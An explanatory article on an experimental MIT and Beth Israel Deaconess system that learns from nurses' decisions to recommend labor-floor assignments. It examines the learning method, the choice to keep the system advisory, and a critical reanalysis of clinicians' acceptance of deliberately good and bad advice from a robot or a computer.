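# The MIT and Beth Israel Deaconess robot assistant for labor-floor nurses

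## The resource nurse's job and why the system only advises

The MIT and Beth Israel Deaconess robot assistant is an experimental decision-support system for hospital labor floors. It recommends which nurse should care for which patient, and in which room, and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation. It is intended for the resource nurse, who assigns staff, beds and rooms. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the system with clinicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and published the results between 2016 and 2018. The software learned from experienced nurses' decisions on a simulated labor floor. Other nurses and physicians then judged its advice in the simulation and accepted about 90 percent of its highest-ranked recommendations. Three clinicians also tried it for three hours on the real floor. The advice came either from a computer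 alone or through a Nao, a small humanoid robot.

### The people and the papers

According to MIT News' *Robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor*, Matthew Gombolay was a doctoral student at MIT when the work began to appear, and MIT professor Julie Shah was its senior author. Their partners at the hospital were Toni Golen and Neel Shah, an obstetrician who called scheduling a labor unit "one of the hardest jobs in healthcare" in Johnson & Johnson's *Robots and Nurses Using Tech to Advance Patient Care*.

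The team first presented the hospital study in June 2016 at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, as *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* (2016). A companion paper, presented soon afterwards at an artificial intelligence conference, described the learning method and a test of it on a missile-defense game from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Two longer papers followed. *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018) is the journal version of the hospital study. It covers 24 participants, up from 17 in the conference paper, and adds a new analysis of response times and a fuller description of the robot. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) extended the learning method and tested it on both the hospital data and the game. Golen and Neel Shah also co-wrote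 that paper. Molina and colleagues examined the nurses' strategies in a 2018 paper for medical readers.

### A busy shift

The journal paper's example of a stressful shift has about 10 nurses, 20 patients and 20 rooms. It lasts 12 hours, and something changes roughly every ten minutes.

A labor nurse can usually care for two patients at once, but only one if that patient is pushing or in the operating room. Ten nurses can therefore cover 20 patients only while none of them is pushing or in surgery. When one patient starts to push, her nurse's other patient needs a new nurse, and every other nurse already has two patients.

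When the floor is short of nurses, the resource nurse can call in more staff, pull a nurse from triage or take a patient herself. She can also delay or cancel a scheduled induction or cesarean section, or ask the physicians to manage a labor more actively so that it ends sooner. Each choice affects the rest of the floor. A patient who goes to surgery needs an operating room, a scrub technician and afterwards a recovery bed. A patient with a dangerous complication such as severe preeclampsia may need her own nurse for the rest of the shift.

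The resource nurse also has to make decisions without knowing what will happen next. Some patients are scheduled for a cesarean or induction, but others arrive unscheduled, and nobody can say exactly when a patient will move from one stage of labor to the next. The nurse's information is on a whiteboard, where staff write by hand each patient's room, nurse, physician and condition. The condition entry covers how far along the pregnancy is, how many earlier pregnancies and births there were, whether the membranes have ruptured, what anesthesia the patient has had, how far the cervix has opened, when she was last examined, and any other illnesses.

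### The job as a scheduling problem

Gombolay and colleagues expressed this job as a mathematical program, a list of unknowns and the rules a solution must satisfy. Each patient is a task, and each stage of her labor is a subtask. A schedule specifies which nurse and room are assigned to each subtask at each moment, how much of the nurse's effort it takes, when it starts and ends, and whether to accept the patient or procedure.

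Ten constraints restrict the schedule. Two of them, in slightly simplified notation, are:

$$\sum_{p} G_{a,p,t} \le C_a \quad \text{for every nurse } a \text{ and time } t$$

$$\sum_{p} R_{r,p,t} \le 1 \quad \text{for every room } r \text{ and time } t$$

Here *p* runs over all the patients' stages of care. *G* is the effort that nurse *a* gives to stage *p* at time *t*, and *C* is the most effort that nurse can give. *R* equals 1 if room *r* is in use for stage *p* at that time, and 0 otherwise. The first constraint limits each nurse's workload. Suppose a nurse's capacity is 2, an ordinary labor patient takes 1 and a pushing patient takes 2. The nurse can then care for two ordinary patients, but not for a pushing patient and an ordinary one, who together take 3. The second constraint prevents two patients from being in the same room at the same time.

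Most of the remaining constraints concern time. Stages must happen in order, each has a minimum and maximum duration, and some have deadlines. Scheduling is difficult because the durations are random, as are the number and type of patients. In the team's model, the probabilities depend partly on the assignments, so a resource nurse who moves staff may also change how long the next stage takes.

### Why the team did not compute the best schedule

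Having written down the problem, the team gives two reasons for not using a solver to find the best schedule.

One difficulty is the size of the search. Scheduling with deadlines and waiting times is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. The journal paper gives two conflicting estimates of the number of possible schedules for the busy shift. The larger is 2 to the power of 74,649,600,000. The team got this exponent by multiplying the number of yes-or-no variables for nurses (43,200), rooms (86,400) and patients (20), but it should have added them because each variable is a separate choice. The correct exponent is 129,620, which still gives a number about 39,000 digits long. The other estimate, at least 2 to the power of 1,000,000, divides the shift into minutes instead of ten-minute steps and is a valid lower bound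 at that resolution. MIT News dropped the superscript, printing this estimate as 21,000,000, and compared it with the number of atoms in the universe.

Counts like these somewhat overstate the work, because solvers for such problems normally use branch and bound. They make one choice at a time and abandon a partial schedule once it is clear that completing it cannot beat the best schedule found so far. But a resource nurse needs an answer within moments, and the floor will have changed again ten minutes later.

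The other reason seems more serious because a faster computer would not remove it. To compare schedules, a solver needs an objective, a formula that scores each schedule, and nobody could write down the one that resource nurses use. For example, someone would have to decide whether it is better to spread patients evenly or to keep one nurse free for the next emergency. Gombolay and colleagues note that experts can usually list what they look at but find it much harder to explain how they weigh those things against each other. Gombolay and Julie Shah had seen the same problem on visits to hospitals and factories, where a few people were extremely good at scheduling but could not easily teach the skill to colleagues.

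In the missile-defense work, the aim was explicit because the game counts the missiles that get through and the cost of the decoys. Gombolay and colleagues could therefore compute optimal schedules. They used what the software had learned from people to give the solver a good starting point, and reached those schedules up to 9.5 times faster than the solver did alone. On the labor floor they had no such score to optimize, so they had the software imitate experienced nurses by comparing the action a nurse took with the actions she passed over, a method they call apprenticeship scheduling.

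### Advice instead of control

The team limited the system to giving advice because of problems at both extremes, although a system that imitates experts could in principle make the assignments itself.

Hospitals already use robots to deliver supplies and medications. These robots can navigate and avoid bumping into people, but they have no information about the patients, so on a labor floor the resource nurse has to tell them what to do and when. Her job is feasible only because the staff nurses understand their patients and do much of what is needed without being told. A fleet of robots that need such instructions could leave her with more work than before.

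The other extreme is a system that decides alone. It may make bad decisions that nobody checks, and it may also make its human supervisor worse at the job. Gombolay and colleagues cite decades of human-factors research in which supervisors of fully automated systems lost track of the situation and performed worse when they had to step in.

The team therefore aimed for the middle levels, 4 to 6, of a ten-level scale of automation associated with the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human-factors standard, describes the levels. At level 1 the system offers no help, and at level 10 it acts without any human involvement. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out that action if the user approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the user vetoes it within a limited time.

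If a nurse is too busy to respond, the system does nothing at level 4 but carries out its suggestion at level 6. Under the same standard, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action when a task is risky and uncertain. Work on a labor floor is both, so the aviation rule would cap automation there at level 4. The team's system stays close to that limit, since it suggests one action and a person has to accept or reject it.

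Leaving the decision to the nurse protects patients only if the nurse weighs the system's advice. The FAA standard warns of automation bias, which is accepting what an automated aid proposes without checking it against other information. It recommends training people to recognize when an aid is unreliable, but acknowledges that such checking can add to their workload. That is a drawback for a resource nurse, whose attention is already stretched.

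### The worry about robots

Using a robot to deliver the advice could make the problem worse. Several earlier studies found that people respond more readily to a physical robot than to a screen. Bainbridge and colleagues found participants more willing to carry out odd requests from a robot in the room than from one on video. Leyzberg and colleagues found the same tendency with advice on logic puzzles. In a study by Kiesler and colleagues, people ate less after getting health advice from a robot in the room than after getting it from a video or an animated character. This is an advantage when the advice is good, but the robots in these studies mostly gave good advice, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a robot is wrong.

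Robinette and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labeled as an emergency guide led volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice, and for several others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them toward an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

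All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it guide badly minutes before. Gombolay and colleagues say that all participants in the study followed, which is slightly too strong. The research covered 42 volunteers, including those in the smaller follow-up tests. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner and colleagues, 2018), a later account from the same research group, counts 27 of 29 people who "followed or stood by" a robot that had failed, and 13 of 13 who followed one that had not. Two people did neither, and standing beside a robot is a weaker sign of trust than following it.

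Even with that correction the result is striking, but it may not carry over to a hospital. Some of the volunteers told the researchers that they thought the smoke was part of an experiment, or that they did not feel in immediate danger. They also had only one decision to make, in a situation few of them can have faced before. A resource nurse makes dozens of decisions in a shift, about a floor she knows well, and has her own grounds for thinking a suggestion foolish. Earlier studies of robot advice had used novices, simple laboratory tasks, or both. Whether experts would be any harder to mislead was still unknown, and the MIT team set out to test it.

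### Trust, dependence and two kinds of error

The evacuation researchers' other experiments show why such a test needs two separate measurements. In an online maze, Wagner and colleagues offered participants a bonus for getting out quickly and gave them a robot guide, which led some of them badly. Those participants reported trusting the robot less, yet many followed it again in the next maze because they thought a poor guide was better than none. In the smoke-filled building, by contrast, 81 percent of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, apparently inferring their attitude from what they had just done.

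Gombolay and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from dependence, which is a behavior. They define trust as a person's attitude that the system will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose, and they measured it by questionnaire. Dependence is what the person does with the advice, and they measured it by counting the recommendations each participant accepted and rejected.

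Dependence on advice can go wrong in two ways. A wrong acceptance, which the papers define as a Type I error, means accepting low-quality advice, such as a suggestion to put a new patient in an occupied room. A wrong rejection, or Type II error, means turning down high-quality advice, such as a suggestion to give a new patient to a nurse who has none. The plain names are safer because one table in the journal paper has the Type I and Type II labels reversed.

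Both errors depend on what counts as high- or low-quality advice. The team had no formula for scoring a schedule, so it used the learned policy's rankings, labeling the highest-ranked action high quality and the lowest-ranked action low quality. Because that policy is a model of other nurses' decisions, a nurse who rejects its top-ranked suggestion may be right to do so.

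## Teaching the system from nurses' own decisions

The policy that ranks the system's suggestions comes entirely from a computer simulation. Seven resource nurses played it for a total of two and a half hours, which covered 60 simulated hours on the labor floor and gave the team more than 3,013 decisions to learn from.

### The simulated floor

The team and the hospital spent a year building the simulation as a training tool, with workshops for nurses, physicians and medical students. They took patient arrivals and the pace of labor from medical textbooks and papers, then adjusted them in trial runs until the simulated floor resembled the real one. The player sees a copy of the floor's whiteboard and assigns rooms and nurses as patients arrive, progress through labor and go to surgery. Molina, Gombolay and colleagues (2018) used the same simulation for a medical study, *Association Between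 Labor and Delivery Unit Census and Delays in Patient Management*, and report that Gombolay, the simulation's main developer, spent more than 120 hours shadowing and interviewing resource nurses in late 2014.

Molina and colleagues point out that many electronic records do not show exactly when a resource nurse made a decision or how full the floor was at the time, and that having observers record this takes a lot of staff time. The team's simulation stores each decision together with the state of the floor, so the team could also work out which options the nurse had passed over.

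The drawback is the simulation's speed. A 12-hour shift takes 30 minutes, so events ten minutes apart on a real floor come 25 seconds apart. The nurses' 3,013 decisions average about one every three seconds, so the count may include moments when a nurse changed nothing, which the method also treats as a choice. The dataset is also small, at the equivalent of five shifts shared among seven nurses.

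Molina and colleagues collected a larger dataset from 13 nurses, who played 17 shifts. The nurses' only goal was to decide as they would in real life. Afterwards, two said the simulation reflected their experience very well and 11 said somewhat well. They had a median of 13.5 years in the role, although six worked as resource nurse twice a month or less. The seven training nurses were probably part of this group, since the journal version of the hospital study refers readers to Molina's paper for an analysis of the study's dataset.

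### From a decision to a recommendation

Apprenticeship scheduling turns each decision into a set of comparisons. At any moment the resource nurse can choose among many assignments, each of which puts a particular patient in a particular room with a particular nurse. The designers describe every assignment by a list of numbers, called features. For the labor floor, Gombolay and colleagues list these features:

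- the type of patient (scheduled induction, scheduled cesarean or unplanned arrival)
- the type of bed, and whether someone is already in it
- how many patients the nurse has as primary nurse, covering nurse, baby nurse or scrub technician

Let *q* be the assignment the expert chose and *r* one that she passed over, and let γ stand for an assignment's features. For every *r*, the software creates two training examples:

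$$x_{q,r} = \gamma_q - \gamma_r, \qquad y = 1$$

$$x_{r,q} = \gamma_r - \gamma_q, \qquad y = 0$$

Here *x* is the input and *y* is the label the software has to predict. The label is 1 if the expert preferred the assignment before the minus sign and 0 if she preferred the one after it.

The team then trained a decision tree on these examples. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in a prediction. The trained tree gives a function *f*(*q*, *r*), which equals 1 if the tree predicts that an expert would choose *q* over *r*, and 0 if not. To make a recommendation, the software compares every available assignment with every other and picks the one that wins most often:

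$$\hat{q} = \arg\max_{q} \sum_{r \neq q} f(q, r)$$

In the general version of the method, a further classifier predicts whether an expert would make the winning assignment now or wait.

### A worked example

The following example is invented and uses only one feature, the number of patients a nurse already has. A new patient arrives. Ana has no patients, Beth has one and Carla has two. The resource nurse gives the new patient to Ana, and this one decision yields four training examples:

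| Comparison | Difference in number of patients | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ana minus Beth | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 |
| Beth minus Ana | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |
| Ana minus Carla | 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 |
| Carla minus Ana | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 |

The table does not compare Beth with Carla, because choosing Ana does not show which of the other two the resource nurse would have preferred.

A tree trained on these examples only has to check whether the difference is below zero, and it predicts 1 if it is. Suppose another patient arrives when the three nurses again have zero, one and two patients. Ana gets two votes for winning against Beth and Carla, Beth gets one for winning against Carla, and Carla gets none, so the software recommends Ana.

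With more features, a tree might favor Ana over Beth, Beth over Carla and Carla over Ana, because nothing in the training forces its predictions to be consistent. An assignment can also get the most votes overall and still lose to another in a direct comparison. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest extra constraints on the tree that would prevent them, but they did not measure how often either occurs.

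### Why the team did not infer a reward function

The best-known alternative is inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes the expert is maximizing some score, called a reward function, and tries to infer that score. The classical algorithm starts with a guess at the reward, computes the best behavior under that guess, compares it with what the expert did, and adjusts the guess. It repeats this until the computed behavior matches the expert's.

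Gombolay and colleagues object to inverse reinforcement learning mainly because of the computation it requires. It must solve the whole planning problem again in every round, and on a busy labor floor solving it even once is intractable. It also needs a model of how the floor responds to each action, or a simulator to practice in. It usually assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state, but in scheduling it also depends on earlier events, such as when each task started. Designers can add that history to the state description, but this makes the number of states even larger.

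The need for a simulator seems a weak objection here, since the team had just spent a year building one. The computing problem is harder to get around. But by avoiding reward functions, the team gave up a way to score schedules, including the nurses' own. A reward function can also help a system work out what its teachers were trying to achieve when they made a mistake, and so do better than they did. Apprenticeship scheduling copies nurses' choices and cannot separate their good decisions from their mistakes.

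Apprenticeship scheduling derives the comparisons from what the expert does, so nurses don't have to state their preferences in a questionnaire. Gombolay and colleagues describe PTIME, a scheduling assistant for office meetings whose developers relied on extensive questionnaires. After about a decade of development, users accepted 60 percent of its suggestions.

### Learning from few decisions

Comparisons also make better use of a small dataset. Suppose a resource nurse is placing one patient and can choose among 10 nurses and 20 rooms, or 200 possible assignments. Comparing her choice with the 199 others produces 398 training examples, half labeled 1 and half labeled 0.

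The system learns from comparisons that always involve two assignments, so a decision tree trained on a floor with ten nurses also works on a floor with eight. If the features of all 200 possible assignments were put into one long input instead, its length would change whenever a nurse went home or a room closed. The software would also need far more data to learn how all those numbers relate to each other. Labeling each assignment separately as chosen or not chosen would be simpler, but one decision would then give 200 examples, 199 of them labeled 0. A useless tree that always predicted 0 would be right 99.5 percent of the time.

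The 398 examples add less than their number suggests, because they all come from a single judgment and half only repeat the other half in reverse. The team still had only about 3,000 decisions by seven people.

Gombolay and colleagues used artificial problems with known answers to test how much data the method needs. They wrote a program to act as the expert and schedule 20 tasks for two workers, switching between three rules depending on whether travel, shared equipment or deadlines were the main bottleneck. They then made the program pick a wrong task at random 20 percent of the time. After learning from 15 of these flawed schedules, the method on average scheduled the right task at least 90 percent of the time when the expert would have acted (sensitivity) and waited at least 90 percent of the time when the expert would have waited (specificity). With error-free schedules, it needed only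 five to reach this level.

This is a good result for so little data, but the test was easier than learning in a hospital in two ways. The artificial expert's mistakes were random, so they tended to cancel out, whereas the software would learn a bad habit shared by several nurses as if it were a rule. The designers also gave the tree the quantities that the expert's rules relied on, such as deadlines and distances. On the labor floor, they had to find out from the nurses which quantities mattered.

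### What the features left out

The designers missed at least one relevant feature. Only one room on the real floor had cardiac monitoring equipment, which makes it the natural place for a patient with a heart condition. The software had no feature for this equipment, so it sometimes recommended a room that was available but less suitable for a heart patient. The team did not know about the equipment when they began testing the system's advice, and learned of the problem only when nurses explained it.

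Gombolay and colleagues describe this omission as easy to fix, and for one room it is. But it had survived a year of design, workshops with clinicians and more than 120 hours of shadowing. The method depends on experts being able to list what they look at. The nurses could describe the cardiac room once the subject came up, but apparently it had not come up before, and a designer has no obvious way of knowing how many similar facts are missing.

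The published feature list counts each nurse's patients but does not mention how far along in labor they are, which suggests another gap. A nurse with one patient who is pushing would look less busy than a nurse with two ordinary labor patients, although neither can take another patient.

Subtraction can also remove information that the designers included. If the software is choosing a room for one patient, her heart condition is the same in every option, so it disappears when one option is subtracted from another. If the designers added a feature for equipment, the tree could use the fact that one room has a monitor, but not the fact that this patient needs one. The designers would have to add a feature that combines the two facts, such as "heart patient in a monitored room", or give the tree the patient's condition without subtracting it.

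The general method attaches facts about the whole problem, such as the share of workers who are idle, to each comparison unchanged. The formulas in the journal version of the hospital study omit this step. If the team used them as printed, the patient's type would also cancel out whenever two options concerned the same patient, so the tree could not learn directly that a cesarean patient and an induction patient need different rooms.

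In the invented example, suppose the resource nurse gives the new patient to Beth to keep Ana free for an emergency. Beth minus Ana is 1, with the label 1. Carla minus Beth is also 1, but with the label 0. The tree can learn nothing from this input because it has two opposite labels, even though the nurse followed a clear and sensible rule. A feature that marks whether a nurse has no patients would solve the problem, but someone would have to think to include it.

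### Experts who may be wrong, or disagree

Even with perfect features, the software would learn what experienced nurses do, which may not be what is best for patients. The missile-defense game keeps score, so the team trained the software only on games in which the player had stopped every missile, and it then beat the average human score in 12 of 16 scenarios. On the labor floor, the team could not pick out the nurses' best decisions this way and had to train the software on all of them. Gombolay and colleagues asked obstetricians and labor-floor professionals to review the learned policy. Their review could catch obvious mistakes, but the reviewers may well share the nurses' habits.

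In shifts simulated by Molina and colleagues, each additional patient in the waiting room was associated with a delay of about 33 minutes in dealing with waiting patients, and with about 14 more minutes between the request for a cesarean and the patient's arrival in the operating room. Some delay may be unavoidable or even sensible on a full floor, and the study did not measure harm to patients. But software that learns from nurses' decisions when to act and when to wait would tend to copy the delays whether or not they were justified.

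The nurses may also have disagreed. Gombolay and colleagues cite Molina's paper as a study of the nurses' various strategies, but it mainly measures how a fuller floor slowed the group as a whole. Its statistical model adjusts for differences between nurses without describing them, so we do not know how much the seven training nurses' approaches differed. If one spread patients evenly and another kept a colleague free, pooling their decisions would give the tree contradictory examples, and the tree might learn a compromise that neither nurse would use.

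Gombolay's later group at Georgia Tech worked on this problem in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Paleja, Silva and colleagues, 2019). Their software attaches to each comparison a short list of numbers representing the person who made the decision, and adjusts the numbers as it learns from that person's choices. For a new user, it starts with average values and updates them after each decision.

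Paleja and colleagues tested the personalized method on artificial scheduling problems in which each expert had different priorities. The original method predicted 45.5 percent of the experts' actions correctly, and the personalized one predicted 96.1 percent. The gap was smaller on a taxi-driving task built from 70 strategies that people had supplied, where the original method scored 75.9 percent and the personalized one 88.2 percent. They did not test the method on the nurses' decisions, so the results suggest that the original method can do badly when experts differ sharply, but not that it did so on the labor floor.

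A personalized model predicts what each nurse would do, but not whose approach is better. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to infer that as well. They assume there is one best policy and estimate how often each demonstrator follows it. On four simulated movement tasks with demonstrators of widely varying skill, their method earned at least twice the reward of rival methods trained on the same mixed data. However, it can reverse good and bad, so an expert has to check a few of its labels.

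The assumption of one best policy may not suit a labor floor either. A nurse who spreads patients evenly and a nurse who keeps a colleague free may be equally skilled but guarding against different problems. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), another study of learning from imperfect teachers, describes different goals among teachers as a more severe problem for its method than different styles of reaching the same goal.

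## Testing whether clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice

Gombolay and colleagues had no score to check the learned policy against, so they asked clinicians to judge the software's advice while running the simulated floor. In half of the sessions, the advice was deliberately bad. The team wanted to know whether clinicians would reject it, and whether they would be less likely to reject it when it came from a robot.

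### Four sessions each

The participants were nurses and physicians from the hospital's obstetrics department, 17 at first and 24 by the 2018 version. None of the seven nurses who had trained the software took part. In his 2017 doctoral thesis, Gombolay argues that these clinicians could judge the advice because they work with the resource nurse and know how she makes decisions. The team does not report how many of the participants had worked as a resource nurse themselves.

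Each participant watched an eight-minute tutorial and then played four ten-minute sessions. The system interrupted about nine times a session to suggest a nurse or a room for a patient, and the participant clicked a button to accept or reject each one.

The Nao robot gave the advice in two sessions, staying in place and gesturing as it spoke, and the computer alone gave it in the other two. Both conditions used the same synthetic male voice and showed the same text in a pop-up box, and the buttons did not work until the voice had finished. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the robot's physical presence and gestures fairly well. Aldebaran, the company that made the Nao, helped fund the study.

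Two of the four sessions had only good advice and two had only bad advice. Some participants had both good-advice sessions first, and others had both bad-advice sessions first. Nobody told them which kind they were getting.

### How the team made bad advice

To produce bad advice, the team started with the action the learned policy ranked lowest. That action was usually impossible, such as putting a new patient in an occupied room.

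In their companion report on the learning method, Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that impossible advice alone would have made the test too easy. Clinicians could have rejected all of it, which would have shown only that the software could avoid errors such as putting two patients in one bed. So the team added a second kind of bad advice. They removed every action that broke a rule of the scheduling problem and chose the lowest-ranked action that remained. This produced suggestions such as sending a patient to triage after surgery or assigning a new patient to a nurse who already had patients. The second is a poor choice when another nurse is free but unavoidable on a full floor.

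The software chose between the two kinds of suggestion at random. The team does not report how often clinicians accepted each kind, although the merely poor suggestions are the harder test of whether clinicians reject bad advice.

### What the clinicians accepted

The counts are more reliable than the percentages in the papers' text. Besides the reversed error labels in the 2018 paper, the 2016 text gives the robot's results to the computer and the computer's to the robot. These are the 2018 counts from Gombolay and colleagues:

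| | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 176 of 203 (86.7%) |
| Good advice rejected (wrong rejection) | 20 of 208 (9.6%) | 27 of 203 (13.3%) |
| Bad advice rejected | 178 of 204 (87.3%) | 193 of 214 (90.2%) |
| Bad advice accepted (wrong acceptance) | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |

The 90 percent acceptance rate in the paper's abstract is for advice from the robot alone. Across the robot and the computer combined, clinicians accepted 88.6 percent of the good advice and rejected 88.8 percent of the bad. MIT News reported in 2016 that both rates were 90 percent, but the robot's counts were 130 of 146 for good advice accepted and the same for bad advice rejected, or 89 percent.

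Clinicians could clearly tell the two kinds of advice apart, but they may have been worse at spotting poor advice than the table suggests. If half of the bad suggestions were impossible and clinicians rejected all of those, the 47 wrong acceptances would all be among the roughly 209 suggestions that were possible but poor. The error rate for those would then be about 22 percent instead of 11.

The team found no statistically significant difference between the robot and the computer. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, was 0.34 for accepting bad advice and 0.24 for rejecting good advice, both above the team's significance threshold of 0.05.

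The robot could still lead to more wrong acceptances than the computer. Recalculated from the counts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 percentage points fewer wrong acceptances with the robot to 9 points more. The team also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, but did not state what difference in error rates it counted as small enough. In the earlier data from 17 people, wrong acceptances were slightly less common with the robot than with the computer, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain.

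Participants usually responded about two seconds after the voice stopped. They took an average of 2.35 seconds to respond to bad advice and 2.05 seconds to respond to good advice. This difference was not statistically significant by the team's own threshold (p = 0.077), though the team treats it as evidence that bad advice slows people down. Responses averaged 2.27 seconds with the robot and 2.14 seconds with the computer, a difference of 6 percent, not the 19 percent printed in the paper.

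The companion report has similar results from 15 nurses, who each played one session with good advice and one with bad. Whenever a patient arrived, the software suggested a ward, a bed and a nurse, and if the participant accepted, the simulation made the assignment for her. The participants accepted 114 of 129 good suggestions (88.4 percent) and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones (88.2 percent). These results should not count as a replication, because the nurses used the same simulation and the same learned policy as in the main study and probably overlap with its 24 participants.

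### Trust and liking

After each session, participants filled in a questionnaire that included a standard measure of trust in automation. On its seven-point scale, trust averaged 5.17 after good advice and 3.22 after bad advice. Trust averaged 4.22 for the robot and 4.16 for the computer, a difference well within chance.

The team also concluded that trust in the robot and trust in the computer were equivalent to within one point. One point is a loose standard, since a whole session of bad advice lowered trust by only about two points.

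Participants liked the robot more than the computer. It scored significantly better on seven of the 37 questionnaire items, and the computer scored better on none. The seven items are mostly about whether the adviser seemed close, sociable or attractive, whether it could be a friend, and whether people would find it interesting to use. None is about whether its advice was good. Four of the seven p-values lie between 0.03 and 0.05, and with 37 items, one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

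Participants' views of the robot also depended less on the quality of its advice than their views of the computer did. The team compared how much each person's ratings changed between sessions with good advice and sessions with bad advice. Ratings changed more for the computer on three items: whether the system was deceptive, whether the participant was suspicious of it, and whether it provided security. The evidence is thin, since all three p-values were just under 0.05. The analysis of the first 17 participants found the same pattern on four items, but only the item about suspicion showed it in both analyses.

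Gombolay and colleagues interpret this as useful tolerance of error. Any adviser will sometimes be wrong, and a nurse who gives up on it after one mistake loses the benefit of its good advice. But in these sessions every suggestion was bad. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), a paper on when to rely on advice from language models, summarizes earlier research in which people rely on a system inappropriately when they trust it more than its abilities justify. People should become more suspicious when all the advice is bad. If their suspicion rises less for a robot, their trust may be less well calibrated to the system's real quality.

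Gombolay gives both interpretations in his thesis. In one passage he writes that views of the robot changed less with the quality of its advice, which matches the reported test. A little later he writes the opposite, that they changed more, and takes this as a sign that people were better at noticing when its advice changed.

### When the advice changed

The 2018 paper also claims that the robot helped people adjust when the quality of the advice switched between the second and third sessions. With the computer, clinicians wrongly accepted 4 of 60 bad suggestions (6.7 percent) before a switch and 9 of 51 (17.6 percent) after one. The team reports that this increase was significant (p = 0.036) and found no significant increase with the robot.

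The p-value comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. The team used two-sided tests for its main comparison of the robot and the computer. A two-sided test here gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant.

The text of the 2018 paper also gives an outdated wrong-acceptance rate for the robot after the switch. Its figure of 16.0 percent comes from the 2016 data, but the new table has 7 of 49, or 14.3 percent. The robot's rate before the switch was 5 of 52, or 9.6 percent. The robot and the computer therefore had similar rates after the switch (p of about 0.65 on recalculation). The computer's rate rose more than the robot's, but that difference could also easily be due to chance (p of about 0.48).

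The "before" and "after" figures come from different groups of only about six people each, so they do not show how anyone's answers changed after a switch. The "before" group had bad advice first, and the "after" group had good advice first. The test also treats each suggestion as if it had gone to a different person. One or two people who accepted almost anything could account for most of the nine wrong acceptances. Even a correlation of 0.1 among each person's answers would raise the two-sided p-value to about 0.18.

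The effect also shrank as the study grew. Among the first 17 participants, 4 of 15 bad suggestions (26.7 percent) from the computer were accepted after a switch. Those 15 suggestions probably went to about two people. With 24 participants, the rate fell to 17.6 percent, although the team describes the larger study as stronger evidence.

Wrong rejections rose from 7 of 57 to 9 of 50 with the computer, and from 2 of 51 to 7 of 56 with the robot. Clinicians made fewer of these errors with the robot both before and after the switch, but the increase was larger with the robot, so this measure does not clearly favor it either.

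To support its claim, the team reports a contrast test, which checks whether a chosen pattern fits a set of averages. Averaged across participants, the wrong-acceptance rate before the switch was 9.7 percent for both the robot and the computer. After the switch, it was 14.4 percent for the robot and 18.4 percent for the computer. By this test, the computer's rate after the switch was the highest of the four (p = 0.002). A similar test on wrong rejections, which after the switch averaged 22.6 percent for the computer and 12.0 percent for the robot, gave the same p-value.

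The gap in wrong rejections is the better evidence for the robot. But a test that compares one average with the other three does not isolate the difference between the robot and the computer after the switch. It can give a low p-value partly because errors were rarer before the switch for both advisers. The team also made no prediction about switches in its original hypotheses.

The effect of the switch is easier to see when both kinds of error are added together. This table recalculates the error rates from the team's counts:

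| Session | Errors with the computer | Errors with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 91 (13%) | 17 of 105 (16%) |
| 2 (before the switch) | 11 of 117 (9%) | 7 of 103 (7%) |
| 3 (after the switch) | 18 of 101 (18%) | 14 of 105 (13%) |
| 4 | 7 of 108 (6%) | 8 of 99 (8%) |

Errors roughly doubled after the switch with both the computer and the robot, then fell again in the last session. When the computer and robot results are combined, the increase from session 2 to session 3 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, though this calculation also treats each suggestion as independent. Clinicians seem to have carried their expectations from one session into the next, whether the computer or the robot was advising them.

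In his thesis, Gombolay suggests that a robot might still help because nurses may listen to it as they would to a colleague. Hospital computers give so many false alarms that nurses learn to ignore them, whereas a colleague who walks over to speak usually has something important to say. This is plausible, but the experiment gives little evidence that the robot had an advantage over a computer.

### When errors are rare

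The team used only good or only bad advice in each session because it expected participants to need time to recognize the advice's quality, and it wanted their responses to settle. This makes the sessions easier to compare, but it also lets participants judge the adviser instead of each suggestion. If half of the bad suggestions were impossible, a participant in a bad session had about a 7 in 8 chance of seeing an impossible one among the first three. Rejecting every suggestion after that would have been a good strategy.

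The counts fit this explanation. Clinicians wrongly accepted about 15 percent of suggestions in their first session of bad advice and 8 percent in their second. Wrong rejections fell by the same amount between the first and second sessions of good advice. Practice with the simulation may explain some of the improvement, but not why errors went back up in session 3.

About half of the advice in this experiment was bad, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A system in use would more likely give good advice most of the time, and a nurse who had accepted 30 sensible suggestions in a row might not look closely at the next one. The participants' error rates may therefore not apply to such a system.

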